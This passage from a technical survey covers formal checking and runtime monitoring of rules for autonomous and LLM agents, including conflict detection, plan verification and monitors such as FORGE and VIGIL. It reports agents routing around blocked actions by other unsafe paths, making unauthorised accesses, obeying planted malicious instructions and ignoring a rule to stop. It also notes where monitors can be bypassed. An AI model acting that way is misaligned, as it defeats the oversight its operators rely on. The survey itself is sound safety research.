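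Other conflicts arise only with unlucky timing. In a home-care version of one of the paper's examples, the agent must text Anna within 40 minutes of calling emergency support, and must send no texts for 30 minutes after Maria asks for quiet. The agent calls at noon, and Maria asks for quiet at 12:10, before it has texted Anna. The ban lasts until 12:40, when the text is due, so the agent has to break a rule. If Maria had asked at 12:05, the agent could have texted between 12:35 and 12:40. Feng and colleagues call this a situational conflict. A rule has a situational conflict if the agent can reach a point where the rule triggers and the agent has broken no rules so far, but anything it does next will lead to breaking one.

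An agent that texts Anna right after calling would have avoided that clash. A situational conflict therefore shows that an agent can get stuck, but not that every agent will, so it is weaker evidence than a proof that the rules are unrealisable. The builders can respond by changing the rules or by making the agent act sooner.

A rule is redundant if removing it would allow no new traces. Suppose the curtain robot must signal as soon as a dressed user asks, and must open the curtains within 20 minutes of signalling. It will then always open them within 30 minutes, so r5 is redundant. If the robot had 40 minutes to open them after signalling, r5 would not be redundant.

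Redundant rules can be symptoms of a mistake. Suppose the home-care agent must call within 10 minutes of a fall, and somebody adds a rule that it must call within 20 minutes of a fall at night. The night rule is redundant because the general rule is stricter. Whoever wrote it probably wanted to give the agent more time at night, which would have required an "unless" clause in the general rule.

The remaining two faults concern the rules' purpose. A rule set is over-restrictive if it makes one of the system's purposes impossible. In the paper's example, a robot must call support within 10 minutes of a fall and leave the user within 15 minutes of the call. The robot must therefore leave within 25 minutes of the fall, although its designers wanted it to stay for at least 30. A rule set is insufficient if an agent can follow every rule and still do something people want to prevent, which Feng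 and colleagues call a concern. For the home-care agent, one concern might be that Maria lies unconscious for ten minutes and nobody gets a call.

### Searching for a trace

For every fault except situational conflict, the tool can search for a trace that matches a set of facts, supplied by the engineer or by the tool itself. A fact resembles a rule, but it requires an event to happen, whereas a rule only governs what follows if the event happens. The tool then checks whether L(Rules) ∩ L(Facts) is empty, meaning that no trace both follows the rules and matches the facts.

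| Possible fault | The tool looks for a trace that | The fault exists if |
|---|---|---|
| Rule r has a vacuous conflict | Keeps every rule and triggers r | There is no such trace |
| Rule r is redundant | Keeps every other rule and breaks r | There is no such trace |
| The rules are over-restrictive | Keeps every rule and achieves the purpose | There is no such trace |
| The rules are insufficient | Keeps every rule and matches the concern | There is such a trace |

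A search for a single trace can't establish a situational conflict, because the tool would have to find a past for which every possible continuation fails.

### Checking rules in pairs or all together

Calinescu and colleagues describe two methods for checking SLEEC rules. One translates each rule into tock-CSP, a process algebra in which an event called "tock" marks one unit of time passing. A program called FDR then combines the rules two at a time and looks for a deadlock, a point where the pair allows nothing further to happen. For example, two rules deadlock if one requires a call before any more time passes and the other forbids the call.

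Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu (2025), in *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs*, describe a conflict between two rules. One requires a call to emergency support within two minutes of a fall, and the other forbids calls for two minutes if the emergency level is low. The output shows a fall, two readings of the emergency level and a row of tocks. A reader has to work out from this that the call is missing and which rules are responsible.

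Checking rules in pairs also misses faults that involve three rules. For example, r5 is redundant given both the duty to signal and the duty to open the curtains after signalling, but not given either one alone.

The other method, which Feng and colleagues use, translates the whole rule set into an extension of first-order logic called FOL*. Every occurrence of an event becomes an object with a time attached. In outline, r5 and r8 become:

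- r5: for every request q made while the user is dressed, there is an opening o with q.time ≤ o.time ≤ q.time + 30.
- r8: for every request q, there is no opening o with q.time ≤ o.time ≤ q.time + 40.

To test r5 for a vacuous conflict, the tool adds the fact that a dressed user makes a request. From that request, a solver called LEGOS derives that an opening follows within 30 minutes (by r5) and that no opening follows within 40 minutes (by r8). These contradict each other, so no trace exists.

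The proof is useful because it contains only the steps needed to derive the contradiction. LEGOS-SLEEC, the tool built on this solver, traces each step back to the original rules and highlights the words involved. For the redundant night rule, it would highlight the fall, the call and the deadlines but not "at night", so the engineer could see that the time of day makes no difference.

Feng and colleagues test for situational conflicts by looking for a state in which a rule triggers while its response is already blocked. A duty to do something is blocked if the agent is under an unavoidable ban that lasts at least until the deadline. A ban is blocked if an unavoidable duty falls due before the ban ends. The test is sound, but it is incomplete because it can miss what they call transitive conflicts, which depend on duties the agent has yet to acquire.

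For example, suppose the robot that leaves after a fall has one more rule. It must call support within 10 minutes of a fall, leave within 15 minutes of the call, and stay for 30 minutes with a user who becomes distressed. If the user falls and becomes distressed at noon, the robot must call by 12:10 and leave by 12:25, but it must also stay until 12:30. From noon onwards, it can't avoid breaking a rule. The test finds no conflict in the noon state, however, because the robot has no duty to leave yet, so nothing blocks its duty to stay.

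Under the paper's definitions, the test would report a conflict in a trace that reaches the call, because the duty to leave is then blocked as soon as it arises. An engineer would learn that the rules about leaving and staying conflict, but not that the outcome was already certain when the user fell.

### What this reasoning costs

*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* studies the complexity of SLEEC rules without deadlines. Each rule becomes a set of ordinary if–then statements, and the main question is whether the rules entail a given obligation. Deciding this is coNP-complete, even if every condition and response is a single yes-or-no statement or its negation.

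The proof uses the "unless" clause to express alternatives. "If not p then r, unless q" is true exactly when at least one of p, q and r is true. Enough such rules can express any formula built from three-way alternatives, and deciding whether such a formula can be true is a standard NP-complete problem. The difficulty arises mainly at design time, when the tool has to cover every combination of circumstances. If a running robot has a reading for every condition, and no condition depends on another rule's response, it can evaluate the rules one by one.

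The paper also identifies a tractable case, in which every condition is a negated statement and every response is a positive one. This restriction is severe, and it rules out a statement that conflict checks need. The translation represents "the robot ought to open the curtains" and "the robot ought not to open them" as two unrelated statements, so a reasoner can derive both from r5 and r8 without finding a contradiction. The engineer has to add a statement that the two can't both be true, just as the description logic version needed an axiom that nothing is both obligatory and prohibited. The added statement contains two negations, and the tractable case allows only one.

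Rules with deadlines need "for every" and "there is", which automatic solvers handle less well. In *Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers*, Mohamed, Feng and colleagues (2025) limited both phrases to finite sets of objects and tested a general-purpose solver, cvc5, on SLEEC problems. Their approach outperformed other ways of handling these phrases on problems that have a solution, and it was competitive with LEGOS on problems that have none. cvc5 is not guaranteed to finish on statements of the form "for every fall there is a call", the form of most rules with a deadline, but Mohamed and colleagues report that it works well on such problems in practice.

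### The fall and the smoke alarm

The conflict between the care robot ALMI's fall and smoke-alarm rules is small enough to check by hand. The table shows the two original rules and the repaired version that Calinescu and colleagues propose.

| Rule | Trigger | Response | Exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | Smoke alarm | Call emergency support within 2 minutes | None |
| R3 | Person on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If the person does not assent, make no call for 4 minutes |
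| R3′ (repaired) | Person on the floor | Call emergency support within 4 minutes | If the person is responsive and does not assent, make no call for 1 minute |

Suppose the robot finds the user on the floor at minute 0 and the user refuses a call. R3 then forbids calls until minute 4, while R2 requires a call within two minutes after the smoke alarm sounds. If the alarm sounds between minute 0 and minute 2, the ban covers that whole two-minute period, so the robot cannot follow both rules. If it sounds at minute 3, the robot can call just after minute 4 and still meet the minute 5 deadline.

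The paper's text gives different numbers. It describes a conflict if the alarm sounds within three minutes, and it refers to a three-minute ban, but the ban in its table of rules lasts four minutes. A three-minute ban would conflict with R2 only if the alarm sounded within one minute. The rules conflict in either case, but repairing them requires the right figures.

The repair shortens the ban to one minute. If the alarm sounds after the fall, the robot now always has time to call between the end of the ban and R2's deadline. The rules can still clash if the alarm sounds first. Suppose it sounds at 10:00:00, and the user falls at 10:01:30, responds to the robot and refuses a call. R2 requires a call by 10:02:00, but R3′ forbids one until 10:02:30, so a robot that hasn't called yet has to break one of the rules. The same happens whenever the alarm sounds between one and two minutes before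 the fall and the robot has made no call. This calculation applies Feng and colleagues' definition of a situational conflict to the repaired rules. Calinescu and colleagues do not discuss the case.

A robot that calls as soon as the rules allow after an alarm avoids this clash if it detects only one fall. But R3′ triggers every time the robot detects a person on the floor. If the detector reports the same person every 30 seconds, and the person keeps refusing, each report starts a new one-minute ban before the previous one ends. No robot can follow both rules if a smoke alarm goes off during this time.

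Calinescu and colleagues describe a solution in the robot's software instead of its rules. The guardrail that enforces R3′ while the robot is running makes an exception for a higher-priority trigger such as a smoke alarm. R2 and R3′ don't include this priority, so a tool that checks the rules can't take it into account. The engineer could add it by limiting the ban in R3′ to cases where no smoke alarm is active. Any ban that began before the alarm would then end within a minute of it, which would leave the robot at least another minute to call.

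### Results from nine systems

For each system, Feng and colleagues paired one or two technical people with one to four non-technical people. Each team wrote its rules and reviewed them by hand before anyone ran LEGOS-SLEEC. The teams then judged whether each fault the tool reported was relevant or spurious.

| System | Rules | Situational conflicts | Redundant rules | Over-restrictive | Insufficient (relevant) | Insufficient (spurious) | Time |
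|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI (home-care robot) | 39 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 30.0 s |
| ASPEN (forest protection) | 15 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 25.3 s |
| AutoCar (priority for emergency vehicles) | 19 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 27.7 s |
| BSN (health monitoring) | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 46.0 s |
| DressAssist (dressing robot) | 31 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 20.3 s |
| CSI-Cobot (factory robot) | 20 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 1 | 25.3 s |
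| DAISY (hospital triage) | 26 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 30.4 s |
| DPA (data-processing agreements) | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 21.4 s |
| SafeSCAD (driver attentiveness) | 28 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 42.4 s |
| Total | 233 | 20 | 8 | 2 | 38 | 6 | |

The tool found no vacuous conflicts, probably because the teams had already removed them by hand. The 20 situational conflicts were harder to spot. Each involved two or three rules and arose only when two or three of each system's 20 to 33 measures had particular values. A person reading 28 rules about driver attentiveness would have little chance of finding all eight such combinations.

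More than half of the relevant faults were insufficiencies, and every system had at least one. The tool can find the other kinds of fault unaided, but before it can find an insufficiency, somebody has to think of a concern and write it down so that the tool can look for a matching trace. Most of the gaps were cases that no rule covered. The teams added a rule in 60% of the repairs, refined one in 23%, and rarely deleted or merged rules.

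There is no sign in these figures that rules with many exceptions conflict more often, though nine systems are too few to tell. The dressing robot had 39 exceptions in 31 rules and 1 conflict, while the driver attentiveness system had 3 exceptions in 28 rules and 8 conflicts. Perhaps somebody added the exceptions to resolve conflicts they had already noticed.

All the spurious reports were about insufficiency, and they arose because the teams had described the concerns too generally. The absence of spurious conflicts is expected because the test for situational conflicts is sound, so every conflict it reports follows from the rules unless the program has a bug. The study doesn't measure how many faults the program missed, which would be more important to know.

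The published counts also disagree. The paper's abstract gives 62 issues, the relevant faults in the results add up to 68, and the table of repairs covers 63. The 38 insufficiencies may include the six spurious reports, which would explain the difference between 68 and 62. *LEGOS-SLEEC* (Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which eight stakeholders also wrote 233 rules, but reports only 40 issues.

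The people who wrote and judged the rules in Feng and colleagues' study also co-authored the paper. The researchers kept them apart from the co-authors who developed the tool, but they were hardly neutral judges of whether its reports were useful. The study probably found fewer faults than it would have in a new project, because several of the systems were already at an advanced stage and the rules had already been reviewed manually. The teams estimated that going straight to the tool would have saved them at least ten hours.

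Later work with the same tool found a conflict like one the home-care agent could face. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a patient-monitoring system that tracks vital signs outdoors. One rule requires the system to keep tracking once it has started, and another forbids outdoor tracking once a patient's more limited consent takes effect. The rules conflict if the patient changes the terms of consent during a walk, and checking consent only before an activity starts does not cover this case.

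### Repairing the rules

The eight stakeholders in Kolyakov and colleagues' study, who included a doctor, a lawyer and a philosopher, had trouble using the first version of the tool. It didn't flag misspelled or undefined names, so they had to guess why a rule failed. Its reports also listed the value of every measure at every moment, although only a few mattered to the conflict.

Kolyakov and colleagues therefore built an editor that catches such errors as people type, and cut the reports down to the relevant measures. They tested the new version with a philosopher, a psychologist, a doctor and a software engineer. All four resolved conflicts 23% to 60% faster than with the old version. But each person used the two versions on different systems, and the new one also completed words automatically, so the figures don't isolate the effect of the shorter reports. For insufficient rules, the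 new reports list existing rules that mention the same events. This helped when the list had three rules but not when it had nine, because reading nine was much like going through the whole rule set.

Kleijwegt and colleagues use a large language model to explain conflicts. Their tool gives the model the rules, the counterexample from FDR and a description of the system, and asks for a scenario in plain English and two possible repairs. In a small trial, two groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology each had 25 minutes to repair a set of four rules containing planted faults:

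| Rule set | Method | Rules resolved | Time | Attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMI | By hand | 2 of 4 | Ran out | 6 |
| ALMI | With the language model | 4 of 4 | 12.5 minutes | 4 |
| ASPEN | By hand | 2 of 4 | Ran out | 8 |
| ASPEN | With the language model | 4 of 4 | 25 minutes | 6 |

Both groups used the language model first and then worked by hand on the other rule set. Practice should have helped them the second time, although they may also have been tired. The measure of success is a larger problem, because the groups were finished when the checker no longer reported a conflict. They could achieve that by deleting a rule, which is one of the repairs the model may suggest. For example, if someone deletes R2 from the ALMI rule set, the remaining rules pass the check, but the robot has no duty to call anyone when the smoke alarm sounds.

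## How is an agent's actual behaviour checked against its constraints?

An agent can still break rules that pass every consistency check. Engineers can look for violations in a model of the agent before deployment, in a plan before the agent carries it out, or in the trace of events while the agent runs.

| Method | What a pass guarantees | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Proof about a model | Every run that the model allows keeps the norms | The real agent does nothing that the model leaves out |
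| Plan checking | Every run that follows the plan keeps the norms | The tools work as described, and the agent follows the plan |
| Monitoring | The agent has broken no norm so far | The monitor receives every relevant event and, if it is to prevent violations, can stop every relevant action |

### Proving that a design keeps its rules

To prove that a model of the design obeys a rule, the engineer describes the design as a process, specifying which events can follow one another and how much time may pass between them. A model checker such as FDR then searches for a trace that the design can produce but the rule forbids. If no such trace exists, the design obeys the rule in every run the model covers, including runs a tester would not think to try.

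Calinescu and colleagues describe a faulty design of the care robot ALMI in which the robot finishes its current task before responding to an emergency, so it can miss the four-minute limit for calling support after a fall.

The delay depends on when the user falls. Suppose the robot takes five minutes to fetch the ingredients for a meal. If the user falls when the robot has a minute left, the call goes out in time, but if the fall happens just as the robot sets off, the call is a minute late. A tester who stages a few falls may see only calls that go out in time, but a model checker checks a fall at every moment the model allows.

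The builders could let a fall interrupt any task, or they could keep the design and limit every task to less than four minutes. The second repair makes the proof depend on the assumption that every task finishes in time, and a sticking door could make that assumption false. The proof also measures the wait from when the robot detects a person on the floor. If the camera takes a minute to recognise a fall, the user may wait five minutes for a call that the proof counts as taking four.

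This check is the last of five stages in the process that Calinescu and colleagues propose, and a design that fails it doesn't get deployed. The method suits a robot whose controller has a manageable number of states, but it is much harder to apply when a large language model chooses the actions. A formal model that covers everything such an agent might do would have to allow almost any action at any time, and few useful norms would hold for it. Researchers therefore check the agent's plans or its individual actions.

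### Checking a plan before it runs

In *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), the language model writes its plan as a flowchart, which software verifies before any tool runs. The framework needs two kinds of specification. The first is a contract for each tool, with a precondition on its inputs and a postcondition on its results. For example, the contract for the home-care agent's phone tool might require that the number come from the address book and guarantee that the tool reports whether anyone answered.

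The second kind covers norms that involve several tool calls, which Soteria expresses as first-order formulas over the trace. One airline rule in the tests requires the agent to check that a customer hasn't flown any part of a booking before it cancels that booking. The consent norm would have the same form:

∀c : Text. ∃c′ : CheckConsent. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.recipient = c.recipient ∧ c′.result = true

In English, every text c needs an earlier consent check c′ for the same recipient with the answer "yes". The variables connect the consent to the recipient, which the description logic version of the norm couldn't do. A formula can also require a value to come from a particular source. For example, a refund amount must come from an earlier lookup of the booking, so the language model can't make it up.

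He and colleagues illustrate the check with a faulty plan for cancelling a flight. The plan looks up the booking and calculates how long ago the customer made it. It cancels if that was within the last 24 hours and refuses otherwise. The verifier follows every path through the flowchart and keeps a formula for what is known at each step. After the lookup, the formula includes the lookup tool's postcondition. On the path that leads to a cancellation, it also includes "hours ≤ 24". The verifier then tries to prove that:

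- the precondition of every tool call follows from what is known at that step,
- the plan can't get stuck, because every step is reachable and at least one branch is always open, and
- the calls along every complete path satisfy all the norms.

The faulty plan fails the last test because it can cancel a booking without checking for flights already taken. The language model receives a description of the fault and tries again, up to a fixed limit (eight retries in the tests). Soteria has a library of verified sub-plans for common procedures, which a larger plan can call like tools. In one experiment, 65 of 68 plans passed within the limit with the library, compared with 38 of 60 without it.

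Soteria also checks each tool call at run time, because the agent may depart from its verified plan. It blocks any call that would break a norm, and the agent can then consult the plan for another way forward. If no plan passes verification in full, the agent works from the best partly verified one, with warnings about the norms that plan has not been proven to satisfy.

Plan checking is most useful for obligations. A monitor can enforce the consent norm by blocking a text, but it can't enforce the fall norm this way, because an agent that fails to call takes no action to block. For example, one rule in the tests requires an agent to read a file back after writing it, and Soteria can verify that every route to the end of the plan includes this step.

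He and colleagues tested Soteria with four language models on 207 tasks. Of these, 50 airline and 114 retail tasks came from τ²-bench, a simulation of customer service. The other 43 were longer tasks with files and documents from the Toolathlon benchmark. The table shows the results for two of the models.

| Model and measure | Airline | Retail | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, unguarded: tasks finished | 64.0% | 53.5% | 30.2% |
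| Claude Opus 4.6, unguarded: finished without a violation | 52.0% | 46.5% | 11.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Soteria: finished without a violation | 88.0% | 90.4% | 18.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, unguarded: tasks finished | 58.0% | 38.6% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, unguarded: finished without a violation | 30.0% | 31.6% | 4.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with Soteria: finished without a violation | 70.0% | 56.1% | 9.3% |

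With Soteria, no model broke a specification on any task. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the run-time check enforces the same specifications that the researchers used to count violations. The researchers also corrected wrongly encoded specifications and added missing ones while auditing the results. Plan verification alone prevented few violations. On the airline tasks, it reduced them from 13 to 10 with one model and from 27 to 24 with another, whereas the run-time check brought them to zero.

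With Soteria, both models in the table finished fewer Toolathlon tasks overall but more without a violation. Soteria also raised the cost of conversations, because it makes a new plan each time the user replies. An airline task with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $0.80 with Soteria and $0.32 without it. On Toolathlon, where one plan is enough, Soteria reduced the cost from $0.97 to $0.43.

### What a growing trace can settle

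A monitor receives a trace that may continue, so it can report a norm as broken only if no continuation could satisfy the norm, and as kept only if no continuation could break it. For some norms, the monitor can never report either result.

| Norm | Can a finite trace show that the agent broke it? | Can a finite trace show that the agent kept it? |
|---|---|---|
| Never contact an outsider without consent | Yes | No |
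| Test the phone line at some point | No | Yes |
| Call emergency support within four minutes of every fall | Yes | No |
| Call emergency support after every fall, with no deadline | No | No |
| After the fall at noon, call by 12:04 | Yes | Yes |

The monitor can never reach a final verdict on the fourth norm, because a missing call may still come, and an agent that has responded to every fall so far may miss the next one. It always reaches a verdict on the last norm by 12:04, because that norm concerns a single fall and has a deadline.

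Fornara, Roshankish and Colombetti (2021), in *A Framework for Automatic Monitoring of Norms that regulate Time Constrained Actions*, build their monitor around single duties like this. A general norm creates a new duty each time its triggering event occurs. Their main example is a traffic zone in Milan, where each car that enters during the day creates a duty for its owner to pay six euros within 24 hours. In simplified form, the fall norm would be:

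```
ON a fall at time T
THEN compute the deadline, T + 4 minutes
     create a duty D
     ON a call to emergency support BEFORE the deadline
     THEN D is fulfilled
     ELSE D is violated
```

The engineer writes a prohibition by swapping the conditions that fulfil and violate an obligation. If the agent must not phone Anna for an hour, a call within that hour violates the prohibition, and reaching the end of the hour without a call fulfils it. The deadline is optional, but Fornara and colleagues point out that nobody can violate an obligation that has no deadline.

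The framework stores events in an OWL ontology and alternates between OWL reasoning and production rules, which have the form "if these conditions hold, do this". When a new event arrives, an OWL reasoner infers what else is true. For example, if the ontology classes every ambulance call as a call to emergency support, an ambulance call fulfils a duty to call emergency support without an extra rule. The production rules then update the duties. A deadline passing also counts as an event, so it can trigger a rule.

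An OWL reasoner can't detect a missed deadline on its own because, under the open-world assumption, it treats a missing entry as unknown. The framework's production rules treat a missing entry as false, so they can record the violation. This works only if somebody enters every event as it happens. If a call is made at 12:03, before the deadline, but the phone company reports it at 12:10, after the deadline, the framework will already have recorded a false violation.

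Exceptions are separate rules that run before the norms they limit, so the builders can add an exception without rewriting a norm already in force. In a description logic, they would have to edit the norm itself. An exception can also depend on an event unrelated to the norm. In one of the paper's examples, a person in quarantine may leave the house if it is on fire. An engineer could similarly lift ALMI's ban on calls when a smoke alarm sounds.

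Fornara and colleagues translated the norms into production rules by hand and tested the framework with a prototype. It can detect a conflict between duties while the agent runs, but they didn't aim to check the norms for conflicts beforehand.

### Rules about where information came from

Some norms depend on where a piece of information came from. Suppose the home-care agent must not pass on anything from Maria's medical file without her consent. If it summarises the file and later quotes the summary in a text to a neighbour, neither the text nor the call that sends it will necessarily mention the file.

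Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, address this with a monitor called FORGE. It records messages, tool calls and results as a graph, in which an arrow links each event to any later event that may depend on it. The norms are rules in Datalog, a logic programming language that allows recursion:

```
Medical(E) :- FromMedicalFile(E).
Medical(E) :- DependsOn(E, F), Medical(F).
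Deny(A)    :- TextsOutsider(A), Medical(A),
              not Consent(A).
```

The first two rules classify an event as medical if it comes from the file or depends on another medical event. The second rule can apply repeatedly, so it can trace the text back to the file through any number of summaries. The third rule blocks the text unless the recorded facts show that Maria agreed, because FORGE uses the closed-world assumption.

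Datalog evaluation always reaches a definite answer in time polynomial in the number of recorded events. With 32 agents running at once, the monitor typically took 0.19 milliseconds to decide whether to allow an action.

FORGE blocks every action that the rules deny, provided that every relevant action passes through the monitor before it takes effect and the recorded facts are accurate. For example, if the agent's code can open a network connection that the monitor doesn't cover, the guarantee doesn't apply to anything sent over it.

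The dependency graph is deliberately conservative. FORGE treats each message from a language model as dependent on the whole conversation the model received. If the home-care agent has read Maria's medical file earlier in a conversation, a text to the neighbour about groceries also counts as medical, so the rule would block a harmless message.

FORGE was tested on MALADE, a system of several agents that looks for links between drugs and health problems. Each agent must get a supervisor's approval before it consults the official database of drug labels. Agents made 40 unauthorised accesses in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it. With FORGE, the system still gave the right answer every time, but the average trial took 67 seconds instead of 59 because blocked agents had to request approval and try again.

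### Turning each rule into a question for a solver

Many agents now use "skills", which are packages of instructions and scripts for a kind of task. A skill's documentation often contains rules, but usually nothing enforces them. *VIGIL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks an agent's trace against such rules.

VIGIL first converts every tool call into an event with an action, named arguments, a success or failure status and a shortened output. A language model drafts the formal rules from the documentation, using only the actions and names that appear in the trace. Most rules follow one of six patterns. The consent norm would be a "precedence" rule, in which a text to x requires an earlier consent for x. Take this trace:

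1. Consent for Anna
2. Text to Anna
3. Text to the neighbour

VIGIL expands the rule into one condition for each event. For event 3, the condition is that event 1 or event 2 is a consent for the neighbour. Neither is, so the condition contradicts the recorded facts. A solver detects the contradiction and identifies event 3 as the action to block. Because the trace is finite, the expansion removes "for every" and "there is" from the rule, so the solver can always determine whether the trace satisfies it.

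VIGIL treats the trace as complete. It checks prohibitions and preconditions before each action, but it checks a duty that a later action could still fulfil only when the run ends. The fall norm without a deadline would therefore get a verdict, though perhaps hours after Maria fell. VIGIL's patterns can limit response time in events but not in minutes, so they can't express the four-minute limit directly.

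Li and colleagues tested VIGIL on 152 recorded runs, of which 72 broke a rule.

| Method | Violations found (of 72) | False alarms (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| VIGIL | 69 | 8 |
| AgentSpec (rules triggered by single actions) | 34 | 12 |
| Progent (lists of permitted calls) | 40 | 47 |
| A language model as judge | 48 | 5 |

VIGIL can miss violations that happen inside a script. In one run, the agent called a program that archived a file and then deleted the original without the required check in between, but the trace contained only the call to the program. Some false alarms came from errors in translating the rules. For example, the translation of a rule about bulk changes to a calendar left out the word "bulk".

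The average check took 4.4 seconds, of which the language model's translation took 4.1. An operator could avoid most of this delay by translating the rules once and storing them. Li and colleagues replayed finished runs in this test, so the results measure detection but don't show how many tasks an agent would complete if VIGIL blocked its actions.

In another 216 runs with published skills, VIGIL raised 44 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 34 as violations. One skill from the software company Databricks tells agents to stop immediately if a command-line program is missing or out of date. An agent ran the version check, didn't get the required result and carried on. The instructions for the later steps didn't repeat the rule, which may be why the agent didn't follow it.

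### Blocked actions and unfinished tasks

An agent that never acts breaks no prohibitions, so a monitor's record of violations is informative only alongside the number of tasks the agent completes. In one study of customer-service agents that Dantas and colleagues report, a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes when the monitor blocked the first.

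Dantas and colleagues rate this study at moderate risk of bias and say others need to replicate it. They give seven of the nine main claims in their survey their lowest certainty rating, which means further studies would probably produce substantially different figures.

More recent results vary widely. Palumbo and colleagues found that FORGE raised the average success rate of three models from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks from τ²-bench, and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. When FORGE blocks an action, it gives the agent the reason, and customer-service rules often permit an alternative, such as asking the customer to confirm.

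FORGE reduced task completion on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which agents handle email, banking, travel and office work. An agent using the older model GPT-4o completed 83.7% of ordinary tasks without FORGE and 62.5% with rules about where each value in an action came from. It completed 33.2% under a stricter policy that forbids any consequential action once the agent has read untrusted material. Many of these tasks require reading material from other people, so a rule triggered by all such material will block much legitimate work.

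These percentages also depend heavily on how researchers set up the unguarded agent. The tests of Soteria and FORGE used the same number of retail tasks from the same benchmark. In He and colleagues' tests of Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.5% of the tasks unguarded, at a low reasoning setting. In Palumbo and colleagues' tests of FORGE, the older Claude Opus 4.5 completed 88.4% unguarded. Soteria's 90.4% is therefore 36.9 percentage points above its own baseline but only 2 points above FORGE's.

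### What the trace has to record

Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, asked whether a more expressive logic helps a monitor when it has to work with the traces that researchers already publish. They used metric first-order temporal logic, which combines temporal operators with time limits and statements about all individuals. They wrote five general norms, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action: deleting something, switching off a protection, moving money, sending data out, or operating a device. The first is:

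G ∀x (destructive(x) → ONCE approved(x))

The researchers then replayed recorded runs from three benchmarks through an existing monitor, MonPoly. In many of the harmful runs, the agent followed malicious instructions planted in material it read.

| Benchmark | Harmful runs flagged | Harmless runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 70.1% of 1,931 | 29.3% of 123 |
| STAC | 71.8% of 483 | The benchmark has none |
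| R-Judge | 23.6% of 301 | 16.3% of 270 |

The detection rate is low on R-Judge because most of its unsafe runs involve what a text means, such as bad advice, and the sequence of actions looks normal. The temporal logic contributed almost nothing to the detection rates on the other two benchmarks, which look respectable. None of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs contains a recorded approval, so the rule "every deletion needs an earlier approval" flags every deletion. A list of forbidden keywords would have given the same results. Two other monitors flagged exactly the same STAC runs as MonPoly, so a software fault is unlikely to explain these results.

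The logic did help where the traces contained more information. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, a norm that flags every transfer caught 79.2% of the harmful runs but also 44.0% of the harmless ones. Kekatos and colleagues replaced it with a norm that flags a transfer only if the payee doesn't appear in earlier account data. This caught 70.0% of the harmful runs and reduced false alarms to 24.0%. The comparison included only 25 harmless runs, but false alarms also fell in a larger set of 700 runs from many models.

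Software also has to translate tool names into the terms that the norms use, and small mistakes in this translation can change the results. Kekatos and colleagues sorted the tools by keyword and treated the letters "ack" as a sign of approval, which also matched unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack. After they corrected this and a similar error, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%.

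None of the three benchmarks records the time of an event, so the researchers had to write their own logs to test norms with time limits. Under a norm that consent lasts 24 hours, MonPoly accepted a data export 12 hours after consent and flagged the same export 48 hours after consent. This shows that the logic can express such norms, but not how well they would work in practice.

Kekatos and colleagues propose that every event in a trace have twelve fields, including its time, the recipient, the source of the information, any approval, and the state before and after. An approval field isn't enough if the user has no opportunity to approve anything. Each AgentDojo run has only one user message, which sets the task, so the user can't approve an action the agent proposes. In an earlier benchmark, τ-bench, the agent must ask for confirmation before it changes anything, and 52.5% of 1,980 recorded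 runs contain the user's permission before the change. The home-care agent's builders would likewise have to make it ask Maria before it contacts an outsider, and log her answer, so that a monitor could distinguish the texts she agreed to from the rest.

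## How do we know that the formal rules say what people meant?

A home-care agent can log every answer Maria gives and still enforce the wrong norm, because "outsider" in the consent norm has at least two reasonable readings:

- Household reading: Outsider ≡ Recipient ⊓ ¬Resident (anyone the agent can contact who doesn't live in the home)
- Family reading: Outsider ≡ Recipient ⊓ ¬FamilyMember (anyone the agent can contact who isn't family)

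Suppose the agent phones only Anna, who lives across town, and Maria hasn't consented. If the consent norm is the agent's only prohibition, the call violates it under the household reading but complies under the family reading. If the agent phones a live-in carer instead, the call complies under the household reading and is a violation under the family reading. Both versions of the ontology are consistent, so a consistency check accepts both. Loading the two definitions together produces a contradiction once Anna is added, but this shows only that the readings differ. The home-care ontology already includes the axiom Daughter ⊑ Outsider, so its author made this choice for Maria, perhaps without noticing.

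A reasoner can at least find the cases to ask Maria about. The engineer names the two readings OutsiderH and OutsiderF and asks the reasoner whether OutsiderH ⊓ ¬OutsiderF can have members. The tableau algorithm constructs an example, a family member who lives elsewhere. The engineer can then ask Maria, "May the agent phone Anna without asking you?", which she can answer without knowing any logic.

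This works only if somebody has thought of both readings. Maria could also judge a list of calls before anyone writes the rule, and the engineer could compare her judgments with the reasoner's output. A mismatch exposes an error, though agreement on twenty calls doesn't guarantee agreement on others.

### From a principle to a rule

Elicitation is the work of finding out which rules people want an agent to follow. In the process that Calinescu and colleagues describe, the participants include ethicists, lawyers, developers, regulators and users. They start from an informal list of the agent's capabilities. Some capabilities raise new norms, as when a camera that recognises falls also films visitors. The agent needs others to satisfy a norm, such as a phone line to get help after a fall. The group then derives each rule in four steps, shown here for the care robot ALMI:

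1. Principle: the group selects principles that matter for this agent, drawing on governance frameworks, professional codes, ethical theory and custom. One of them is human autonomy.
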